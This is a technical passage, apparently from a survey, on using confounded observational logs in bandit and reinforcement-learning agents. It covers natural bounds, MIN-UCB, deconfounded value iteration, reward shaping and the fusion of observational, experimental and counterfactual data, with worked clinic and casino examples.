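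Bareinboim and colleagues' conclusion that the log never does harm is true of the guarantee, but not of every stretch of rounds. In the second clinic, where the log is the same but treatment 0 never works, the caps of 0.8 and 0.3 lead the agent to give treatment 0 to about 100 patients before it tries anything else, losing 13 recoveries. Plain UCB would lose about five over the same period. The two totals are almost equal by the 500th patient.

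The method treats the bounds as exact, but they are estimated from the log and so have sampling error. With 5,000 cases, the cap of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.006, which hardly matters, but with 50 cases the standard error is 0.065. If chance pushes the best action's cap below another action's true reward, the agent could avoid the best action forever. Adding a margin for sampling error to each cap prevents this with little downside.

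### Why a biased log can't help without a limit on its bias

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove a result that seems to rule out such a method. In their setting, an action's average reward in the log may differ from its average reward when the agent acts. They show that without a known limit on this difference, no agent can do better than plain UCB when the two averages agree and also do no worse than plain UCB when they differ.

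The proof compares two worlds with identical logs, which show action A as slightly better than action B. The log is accurate in the first world, but in the second, B is slightly better when the agent itself chooses the actions. To benefit from the log in the first world, the agent must try B less often than plain UCB would. But only trials of B can distinguish the worlds, so in the second world the agent keeps choosing A for too long.

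If the logged gap is 0.1 and there are T = 10,000 rounds, the gap equals T^(−1/4). An agent that improves on UCB's growth rate in the first world then has regret in the second that grows at least as fast as T^(3/4), while plain UCB's regret grows no faster than about √T. Even an infinitely long log wouldn't help, because more data would make the estimates more precise without removing the confounding.

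Cheung and Lyu therefore give the agent a bias limit V for each action, a number that the difference between the logged and true averages can't exceed. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two scores for every action. One is an ordinary UCB score. The other is

pooled average + uncertainty bonus for the pooled data + V × (share of the pooled cases that come from the log)

Both scores are optimistic estimates of an action's reward. For each action, the algorithm keeps the lower score, which is more informative, and then takes the action whose kept score is highest. If V is large, the second score is high and the algorithm behaves like plain UCB.

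The benefit depends on the direction of the bias as well as its size. Let Δ be how far an action falls short of the best one, and let ω be V plus the action's logged average minus its true average. Up to constant factors, each logged case of the action replaces (1 − ω/Δ)² online trials if ω is below Δ, and none otherwise.

| Bias limit V | Logged average minus true average | ω | Trials replaced per logged case |
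|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.025 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | +0.025 | 0.325 | 0 |

A log that understates a bad action's reward is more useful than one that overstates it by the same amount, because the agent stops choosing that action sooner. In simulations with four actions and 10,000 rounds, MIN-UCB beat plain UCB when the limit on the log's bias was tight and matched it when the limit was loose. A version that always used the pooled score did badly with a loose limit. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) studies the related problem of identifying the best action in few trials. Its simulations include logs whose bias helps by raising the best action's average and lowering the others'.

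The natural bounds do not contradict the impossibility result, because they supply a bias limit. Cheung and Lyu place no limits on average rewards and allow any relation between the log and the online environment. The natural bounds assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that both datasets come from the same population, with only the choice of action differing. The logged average for an action is then correct for everyone who received it, and can be wrong only about the rest. It can understate the true average by at most

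(1 − P(x)) × (1 − E[Y|x])

For treatment 1 in the original clinic, this is 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175. Adding it to the logged rate of 0.125 gives 0.3, the cap from before. In the clinic with the smaller gap, the amount is 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125, and adding it to the logged rate of 0.375 gives a cap of 0.5. If V is set to 0.175 in the original clinic and 0.125 in the other, MIN-UCB's condition that ω is below Δ is equivalent to the cap being below the best action's reward. Under both methods, the log is therefore useful for treatment 1 in the original clinic and useless in the other.

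Clipping becomes unsafe if the log comes from another hospital, or from before a change in the disease, because the natural bounds then describe the logged population and may exclude the true effect in the new one. The engineer then needs a limit on how much the two populations differ. If the limit is too low, it can mislead the agent. Without a limit, the agent is left with plain UCB.

### Bounds for a sequence of decisions

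With several decisions in a row, the agent has to limit how each action changes the state as well as the final reward. For a first treatment x given in state s, the chance that the patient moves to state s′ lies between

P(s′,x|s) and P(s′,x|s) + 1 − P(x|s)

These are the natural bounds with the next state in place of the reward. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated a two-stage treatment in which doctors gave treatment 1 to 79 per cent of patients in one starting state and treatment 0 to the other 21 per cent. The log limits the probability of one particular next state to between 0.43 and 0.65 under treatment 1, where the true value is 0.55, and to between 0.11 and 0.90 under treatment 0.

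The agent keeps every model that fits both these bounds and, within sampling error, the results of its own trials. It picks the most favourable of these models, treats one patient using the best policy under that model, and updates the set with the result. As the set shrinks, the agent either confirms that the policy is good or moves on to another.

As with a single decision, the log helps when it gives an upper bound on a bad policy's value that is lower than the value of the best policy. In one version of the simulation, the best policy succeeded 68 per cent of the time. The upper bound from the log was 63 per cent for the policy of always giving treatment 1 and then treatment 0, and the agent with the log did far better than the one without it. In another version, the upper bound for the bad policy was 99 per cent and the log made no difference.

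Longer treatments create a separate problem because the number of possible histories grows fast. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020) note in *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that in some environments every learning algorithm has regret at least proportional to √(NT), where N is the number of combinations of treatments and patient characteristics. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

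A causal diagram can reduce this number before learning starts. Suppose a first treatment changes a symptom, but only the second treatment affects recovery, and no hidden cause connects the symptom with recovery. If each variable has two values, there are two choices of first treatment and 16 rules for choosing the second from the first treatment and the symptom, which makes 32 policies. The diagram shows that the symptom doesn't help with the second choice. Once the agent ignores it, the first treatment has no effect on recovery, so only two policies remain. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that removing irrelevant inputs and treatments this way, in any order, always leads to the same smallest set of policies.

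Their algorithm then uses the diagram again to split the remaining model into parts that the agent can estimate separately, each involving few variables. They also use confounded logs to speed up the search. They tested their methods on multi-stage treatments for lung cancer and breathlessness.

### Correcting the log before using it

Bounds require few assumptions, but they can only exclude policies. If the engineer knows enough to correct the log for confounding, the agent can use it as additional trials. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) does this for two kinds of log. The first records enough of the hidden causes for a back-door adjustment. The second records none of them but includes an intermediate step that permits a front-door adjustment. In both cases, the agent can't see the hidden causes when it acts.

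The earlier example of the drug and patients with a natural resistance is of the first kind if the old log records blood pressure but the agent must act without knowing it. Adjusting for blood pressure replaces the log's misleading averages with the survival rates the agent would measure by experiment, 25 per cent with the drug and 40 per cent without it. The agent can therefore leave most patients untreated from the first day.

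The algorithm, deconfounded optimistic value iteration, fits each step of the ordinary value recursion to both the agent's own data and the adjusted log, then adds an exploration bonus. The bonus measures how much information a new trial would add to these two sources, so it is small for actions that the log covers well.

Wang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

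F × √(d³H³T)

Here d is the number of features that describe a state and action, H is the number of decisions in an episode, and T is the total number of steps. F shrinks towards zero as the adjusted log becomes more informative. If the log adds no information, F is only a logarithmic factor and the limit is the usual one for learning without a log.

They point out that an earlier method by Zhang and Bareinboim, which relies on bounds, assumes less but has the same long-run regret as purely online learning. The correction keeps its advantage for any number of steps, but it depends on a valid adjustment. If the recorded variables don't block every back-door path, the agent is again pooling biased data, and its small bonuses will discourage the trials that could reveal the mistake.

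### Fitting one model to both datasets

An agent can also combine the log with its own trials, using each to correct the other. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a door that has two buttons. A light is red 60 per cent of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind agent should press A, which works 60 per cent of the time.

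Suppose the log comes from a person who sees the colour and always presses the right button. Both buttons then have a success rate of 100 per cent in the log, which tells a naive learner nothing about which is better. The method of Gasse and colleagues has two steps:

1. Fit a single model with a hidden variable to both datasets. The environment must work in the same way in both, but the hidden variable may affect the other person's choices and must not affect the agent's.
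2. Average over the hidden variable to predict what happens when the agent acts without seeing it.

Suppose the agent has pressed each button five times and each has opened the door twice, so its own data don't show which is better. In the log, the person pressed A and opened the door in 60 per cent of all cases. A would have worked in those cases whoever had pressed it, so a model that fits a long log must give A a success rate of at least 0.6. The same argument gives a minimum of only 0.4 for B, and the agent can choose A.

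Gasse and colleagues prove that the method is correct and that, with an unlimited log, it gives better guarantees than the agent's own data alone. They tested it on small artificial problems. The person whose actions were logged does not have to act well or share the agent's goals. But both datasets must come from the same environment, and the model's hidden variable must have enough possible values to represent whatever the person was responding to. With too few values, the model cannot fit either dataset properly, and the combined prediction may be worse than one from the trials alone.

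### Using the log to shape rewards

In long tasks, an agent may act for many steps before it earns anything. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way to guide it. A careless design can backfire, for example if a robot earns points for approaching a goal and learns to circle around it. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each state a number, its potential φ, and changing the reward to

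reward + φ(next state) − φ(current state)

Over an episode, every potential except the first and last cancels. The last is zero by definition, and the first is the same for every policy, so shaping can change how quickly the agent finds the best policy but not which policy is best.

A good potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. Estimating this from a confounded log causes trouble, because a demonstrator who sees more than the agent can do well in states where the agent can't. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, calculate an upper bound instead:

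V(s) = max { P(x|s) [R(s,x) + Σ P(s′|s,x) V(s′)] + (1 − P(x|s)) [b + max V(s′)] }

The outer maximum is over actions x, the inner one over next states s′, and b is the highest possible reward for one step. V on the right refers to the next step of the episode. The formula has the same form as the worst-case recursion from the Atari experiments, but where the demonstrator took an action other than x, it uses the best possible result instead of the worst. Optimism suits an agent that can still experiment, because the agent will find out if it has overrated a state but might never visit one it has underrated. If there are several logs, the agent uses the lowest upper bound for each state, since all the bounds are valid.

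One of their examples is a robot in a hallway that can take small or big steps. While it is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, and a big step makes it unstable without moving it forward. While it is unstable, a hidden coin toss decides which step size works. The right size moves it forward and makes it stable again, while the wrong size leaves it unstable and takes away a point. Each move forward earns a point.

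With ten steps left, a robot that can't see the coin can expect 10 points if it is stable and about 8 if it isn't. A skilled demonstrator who senses the coin earns 10 from either state, so that log makes balance look worthless. A clumsy demonstrator always picks the wrong size. Applied to the clumsy log, the upper-bound formula gives 10 and 8, which happen to be exactly right. With these potentials, shaping adds about one point when an unstable robot regains its balance and subtracts about one when it fails to. Potentials from the skilled log would subtract one point in both cases and so provide no guidance. (These figures follow from the stated rules. Li and colleagues print true values of 5.5 and 5.0 and bounds of 9.5 and 9.0, which have the same order but don't follow from those rules.)

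Li and colleagues build the potentials into a multi-step version of UCB. For state-action pairs that are clearly inferior according to the potentials, the regret bound grows with the fifth power of the episode's length instead of the sixth. With 20-step episodes, that part of the bound is 20 times smaller.

The experiments used four small grid worlds in which wind blows the agent off course. The learner, unlike the demonstrators, could not sense the wind. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and touching lava carried a penalty of 1. In two of the worlds, one demonstrator took a safe detour and another took a short route past the lava, but moved only when the air was still. Potentials based on the ordinary values in these logs drew the learner towards the short route, where the wind kept pushing it into the lava. With potentials based on the upper bounds, the learner soon settled on the detour.

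In the hardest world, only one of the three coins was worth trying for, and the other two were traps for an agent that couldn't sense the wind. The upper bounds again led to the best policy. In an open world without lava, all the shaping methods did equally well because the log added little useful information.

Comparing the shaping methods with each other is more informative than comparing them with unshaped UCB. Unshaped UCB assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with very high estimates, and Li and colleagues expected this alone to make it do badly in worlds with negative rewards.

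### From grids to robot joints

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the method to tasks with continuous states and actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. They add a discount factor and prove that, if every action has some chance of occurring in every state, the recursion converges to a single solution, which is a valid upper bound.

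The formula can't run as written, however. Any exact joint movement has probability zero, and a program can't search every possible state for the best one. Juliani and colleagues therefore make three approximations:

- a neural network stores the upper bound for each state;
- an average over the demonstrator's likely actions replaces the maximum over all actions, on the assumption that the demonstrator is competent;
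- a search among plausible nearby states replaces the search for the best state anywhere.

The last two can lower the result, so the learned potentials may no longer be upper bounds. Potential-based shaping still doesn't change the best policy, even when the potentials are wrong.

Juliani and colleagues use the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers. The demonstrator sees all 11, but the learner doesn't see the angle of the thigh joint. Without that number, a standard learning algorithm reached less than half the performance of one with full information. Shaping with values from a conservative offline method, which is cautious about rare actions but assumes no confounding, did not solve the problem. Juliani and colleagues report that their potentials consistently beat both no shaping and shaping methods that ignore confounding, in Hopper and other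 simulated tasks.

The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover Hopper. The theorem assumes that the hidden causes at each step don't depend on earlier ones, but a joint's angle depends on where the joint was a moment before. Good results on Hopper are therefore evidence that the method tolerates some violation of its assumptions.

### Choosing a method

How an engineer should use a log depends mainly on what they know about the confounder. The log and the agent's trials must come from the same population, except in the last two rows of the table.

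| What the engineer knows | How to use the log |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden affects both the actions and what follows them | Pool it with the agent's trials |
| The log records the confounder, or an intermediate step that permits a front-door adjustment | Adjust it, then count it as additional trials |
| The confounder is unknown, rewards have known limits, and there is one decision | Clip UCB scores to the natural bounds |
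| The same, with a few decisions and few states | Bound the transitions and rewards, then plan optimistically within the bounds |
| The same, with long episodes and a confounder that is new at each step | Use upper bounds on state values to shape rewards |
| A hidden variable with a manageable number of values could explain the recorded choices | Fit one model to the log and the agent's trials |
| The populations may differ, but the logged averages are off by at most a known amount | Use MIN-UCB with that amount as the bias limit |
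| The populations may differ by an unknown amount | Ignore it and learn from the agent's own trials |

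## Combining observed, experimental and counterfactual rewards in one estimate

An agent that records its intended actions can also use observational and experimental data to help estimate counterfactual rewards, because one equation links all three. In Forney and colleagues' casino example, this lets the agent learn the best rule from fewer plays.

### The equation that links the three sources

In the first clinic, the imposed recovery rate was the average of the counterfactual rates, weighted by how common each intention was. The same holds for any number of actions:

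E[Y|do(x)] = Σ E[Y_x|x′] P(x′)

A trial gives the left-hand side of the equation. The log gives two parts of the right-hand side, the share of people with each intention, P(x′), and the reward in the one cell where the intended and final actions agree. The agent needs the remaining rewards.

With two actions, each equation has only one unknown. In the two-machine casino, half of the gamblers favour each machine. The win rate is 0.15 in the log and 0.30 in the trial, so gamblers who went against their inclination would win at a rate of (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15)/0.5 = 0.45.

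With K actions, the table has K² cells. The log fills K of them and the trial supplies K equations, so K² − 2K values remain undetermined. This means zero undetermined values for two actions, three for three actions and eight for four.

The four-machine casino shows how much this can matter. The table gives machine 0's win rates in that casino and in an imaginary mirror casino, where the owners have reversed the order of the payouts.

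| Machine the gambler intended to play | Greedy Casino | Mirror casino |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known from the log) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average (known from the trial) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The other machines follow the same pattern, so the two casinos have identical logs and trial results. But if every gambler moves on by one machine, they win 60 per cent of the time in the first casino and 30 per cent in the second.

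The agent has to play some of the cells to find out which casino it is in, but it doesn't have to play them all. Suppose it has learned that machine 0 pays 0.30 to gamblers who intended machine 1 and 0.50 to those who intended machine 2. Each intention has a share of a quarter, so these two groups and the group from the log contribute 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50) = 0.25 to the average of 0.40. The rate for gamblers who intended machine 3 must be

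(0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.60

The agent can therefore fill the whole table by playing eight cells instead of twelve.

### Three estimates of one cell

In practice, the agent has only a few plays in each cell, so it can only estimate the other rates. Forney and colleagues therefore estimate each cell's rate in three ways.

The direct estimate is the average reward in the cell itself.

The cross-intent estimate solves the equation for the cell, as in the calculation above. For machine x and intention x′, let A(x) be the part of the trial's average that remains after subtracting the contributions of gamblers with other intentions:

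A(x) = E[Y|do(x)] − Σ E[Y_x|i] P(i), summed over all intentions i except x′

The cross-intent estimate is then A(x) / P(x′), which in the example is 0.15/0.25.

The cross-arm estimate brings in another machine, k, played by gamblers with the same intention:

A(x) × E[Y_k|x′] / A(k)

For example, machine 1 pays 0.50 to gamblers who intended machine 3, and its A is 0.40 − 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 0.125. The estimate for machine 0 is 0.15 × 0.50/0.125, which is again 0.60. Forney and colleagues repeat this calculation with each of the other machines and average the results.

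Inverse-variance weighting then combines the three estimates, giving noisier estimates less weight. For example, an estimate of 0.50 with a variance of 0.01 gets twice the weight of an estimate of 0.60 with a variance of 0.02, so combining these two gives about 0.53.

### The fused agent

Forney and colleagues build these estimates into Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on random draws from the evidence so far. In each round, the agent takes these steps:

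1. Record which machine the gambler intends to play.
2. For each machine, draw a plausible win rate based on its wins and losses among gamblers with that intention. After 12 wins and 8 losses, most draws fall between 0.4 and 0.8. Where the intended and final machines agree, the wins and losses in the log count too.
3. Combine each draw with the machine's cross-intent and cross-arm estimates.
4. Play the machine with the highest combined score.
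5. Add the win or loss to the cell for that intention and machine.

They compared four agents on simulated four-machine casinos, with 1,000 repetitions of 3,000 rounds each:

- ordinary Thompson sampling, which used experimental data and ignored intentions;
- an agent that sorted its own plays by intention but had no other data;
- an agent that did the same and also had the log;
- the fused agent, which had the log, the trial results and its own plays sorted by intention.

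In the Greedy Casino, the fused agent's regret was 42.23, compared with 65.04 for the agent that had the log but not the trial. In the other test, one machine had the highest average in the trial but was the best choice only for gamblers who already intended to play it. The fused agent's regret in that test was 36.91, compared with 64.70 for the other agent. Forney and colleagues report that the fused agent also did better across a wide range of other payout tables.

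Most of the benefit in the casino comes from recording intentions. An agent that ignores them loses about 600 wins over 3,000 rounds. Using intentions and the log cuts that loss to 65, and fusion cuts it by another 23. Those 23 wins come early, so fusion matters most when the agent has few rounds or each bad choice has serious consequences.

The fused agent also had the trial results, which its closest rival lacked. Its lead shows that those results were useful, but not that its method is the best way to use them. None of the four agents used the cross-intent estimate without the cross-arm one, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

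### Why the cross-arm estimate adds nothing new

The cross-arm formula can be rearranged as

A(x) / [A(k) / E[Y_k|x′]]

The bracketed term is another way to calculate P(x′), the share of gamblers with intention x′. For machine 1, it is 0.125/0.50 = 0.25. The cross-arm estimate is therefore the cross-intent estimate with that share re-estimated from another machine's rewards.

The agent doesn't need to re-estimate the share, which is already one of its most accurate estimates because it records an intention in every round and can also count the choices in the log. The cross-arm estimate still needs every cell that the cross-intent estimate needs, plus a full row for the other machine, so it can't fill a cell that the cross-intent estimate leaves open.

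It can also add a lot of noise. When Forney and colleagues average over the other machines, they give most weight to those whose rewards are estimated most precisely for the current intention. With a long log, most weight goes to the machine the gambler intended to play. For gamblers who intended machine 3, the re-estimated share is then A(3)/0.20, where A(3) is only 0.05 and depends on three cells the agent has to learn by playing.

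| Estimates of those three cells | Re-estimated share | Cross-arm estimate for machine 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each 0.05 too low | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Exactly right | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Each 0.05 too high | 0.06 | 2.40 |

A win rate of 240 per cent is impossible, so a program would at least have to cap such values. Errors this large are common early on. With 20 plays in each of the three cells, their total error is at least this large about four times in ten.

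### What the weights leave out

Inverse-variance weighting works well when the estimates are independent and their variances are right. Neither condition holds here.

The cross-intent and cross-arm estimates both contain A(x), so sampling error in one cell shifts both in the same direction. The weighting treats the resulting agreement as if it came from two independent sources.

Forney and colleagues also set the variance of the cross-intent estimate too low, at the average of the variances of the cells it uses. The errors in those cells add up, so if all intentions are equally common, the true variance is the sum of the cell variances, which with four machines is three times the average. The gap is larger for rare intentions because the formula divides by the intention's share. If an intention has a share of 0.1, the other three have 0.3 each, and the cells are equally noisy, the true variance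 is 27 times the average.

If the agent has 20 plays in every cell that the log doesn't fill, and the log and trial are very large, the cross-intent estimate for machine 0 has twice the variance of the direct one. It should therefore get half as much weight as the direct estimate, but the averaging rule gives it one and a half times as much. Combining the two estimates with the right weights makes the 20 direct plays as informative as 30, while the averaging rule makes them only as informative as about 23.

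The rule also doesn't account for the trial's sampling error. If the trial tested each machine on 1,000 gamblers, the measured average has a standard error of about 0.015. Dividing by a share of 0.25 raises this to 0.06, about the standard error of an average over 60 direct plays. More rounds of play don't reduce this error, so the agent should rely less on the trial as its own data grow.

The agent can avoid these problems more simply by fitting each machine's row of the table in one step. It looks for rates that agree with its own plays and the log, and whose weighted average agrees with the trial, within each source's margin of error. This gives the right weights automatically and makes the cross-arm estimate unnecessary.

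### When the watched agents differ from the learner

The log can fill a cell only if the people it records formed their intentions in the same way as the people the agent now advises. Forney and colleagues assume this when they call the agent exchangeable with those it observes.

Suppose the log covers typical gamblers, but the agent advises a group who have picked up a tip. Each of them intends to play the machine after the one a typical gambler would choose, and would win 60 per cent of the time on it. The agent uses the log's 0.20 as their win rate on the intended machine, so it moves everyone to another machine, where they win at most half the time. If the log has 1,000 plays of a machine, the agent would need another 3,000 plays by people who intended to play that machine before its pooled average reached 0.50, and the low estimate gives the agent little reason to make them.

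Comparing how often people intend each machine would not reveal the problem, because every machine still has a quarter of the intentions. Other checks would:

- The row no longer fits the trial. For this group, the cells outside the log pay 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so with the log's 0.20 the row averages 0.30 instead of 0.40.
- The estimates of a single cell disagree. The cross-intent estimate for the cell that really pays 0.50 comes out at 0.90.
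- People who carry out their intention do better than the log predicts. If the agent lets ten of them do so, five or more will win about 83 per cent of the time. If the log were right, that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time.

The agent can then drop the log and calculate the missing rate from the trial as (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.60. This works only if the trial's results hold for the new group. If the trial is also unrepresentative, its errors and the log's could cancel, and the row would appear to fit.

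Differences between the observed agents can also hide a better policy. Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, describe two doctors who choose between two drugs. Recovery depends on a patient's social status and on whether the patient asked for an advertised drug, neither of which is recorded. One doctor responds to both, while the other ignores requests. Each doctor prescribes each drug to half of their patients.

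| Recovery rate | Drug 0 | Drug 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Patients of the doctor who responds to requests | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Patients of the doctor who ignores requests | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Applying the equation to the trial and the log of the doctor who ignores requests shows that this doctor should always do the opposite of what they intend. Patients about to get drug 0 would recover 80 per cent of the time on drug 1, and patients about to get drug 1 would recover 65 per cent of the time on drug 0. Reversing every choice would raise the doctor's overall recovery rate from 67.5 to 72.5 per cent. If the agent used the other doctor's log instead, every cell would be 0.70, and reversing choices would seem to bring no benefit.

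An agent that knows both doctors' intentions for each patient can raise the recovery rate further, to 77.5 per cent. For example, when both doctors favour drug 0, drug 1 cures 90 per cent of patients.

Asking every doctor about every patient soon makes the table too large, since ten doctors choosing between two drugs can give 1,024 combinations of answers. Forney and Bareinboim therefore show the doctors the same cases and group those who almost always agree. This comparison requires no outcomes, so it also gives an early test of exchangeability. In their simulation of ten doctors and 10,000 patients, regret was 154 when the agent treated every doctor separately, 68 when it learned the groups as it went, and 47 when it first asked the doctors about 20 well-chosen cases from an earlier trial.

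### Few tests outside simulations

The fused algorithm appears to have been tested only on simulated bandits, and the doctors in Forney and Bareinboim's experiment were simulated too. Bareinboim and colleagues' newer tests go beyond bandits to the inventory shop, played in episodes of ten decisions. These tests are also simulations, and their agents learn from intentions without using the fusion formulas. Park and Lee extend the theory to a wider class of counterfactual actions, in which an agent that knows the causal diagram can give different parts of a system different values of the same action.

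The UCLA thesis *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose* reports human-subject experiments on decisions that take intentions into account. These support the idea behind the fused agent more than its formulas. Willey and Forney (2025), in *AI Recommendations Impaired Performance in a Confounded Decision-Making Task*, gave people a word-association task with a hidden confounder, with or without advice from a fake AI assistant. The advice made people do worse. The study didn't test data fusion, but a fused agent also gives advice. If that advice changes how people form their intentions, data logged before the agent was introduced no longer describes those intentions.

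A real test could start from an ordinary medical trial. Forney and Bareinboim point out that researchers can ask doctors what they would have prescribed for each participant, even after the trial is over, as long as the doctors don't know which treatment the patient received or how it turned out. Their answers would add intentions to existing trial data at little cost. But doctors working from a patient's file would see only what was recorded. If the hidden cause was something a doctor would notice only in person, such as how frail the patient looked, their answers would add no information about it to what is already in the file.
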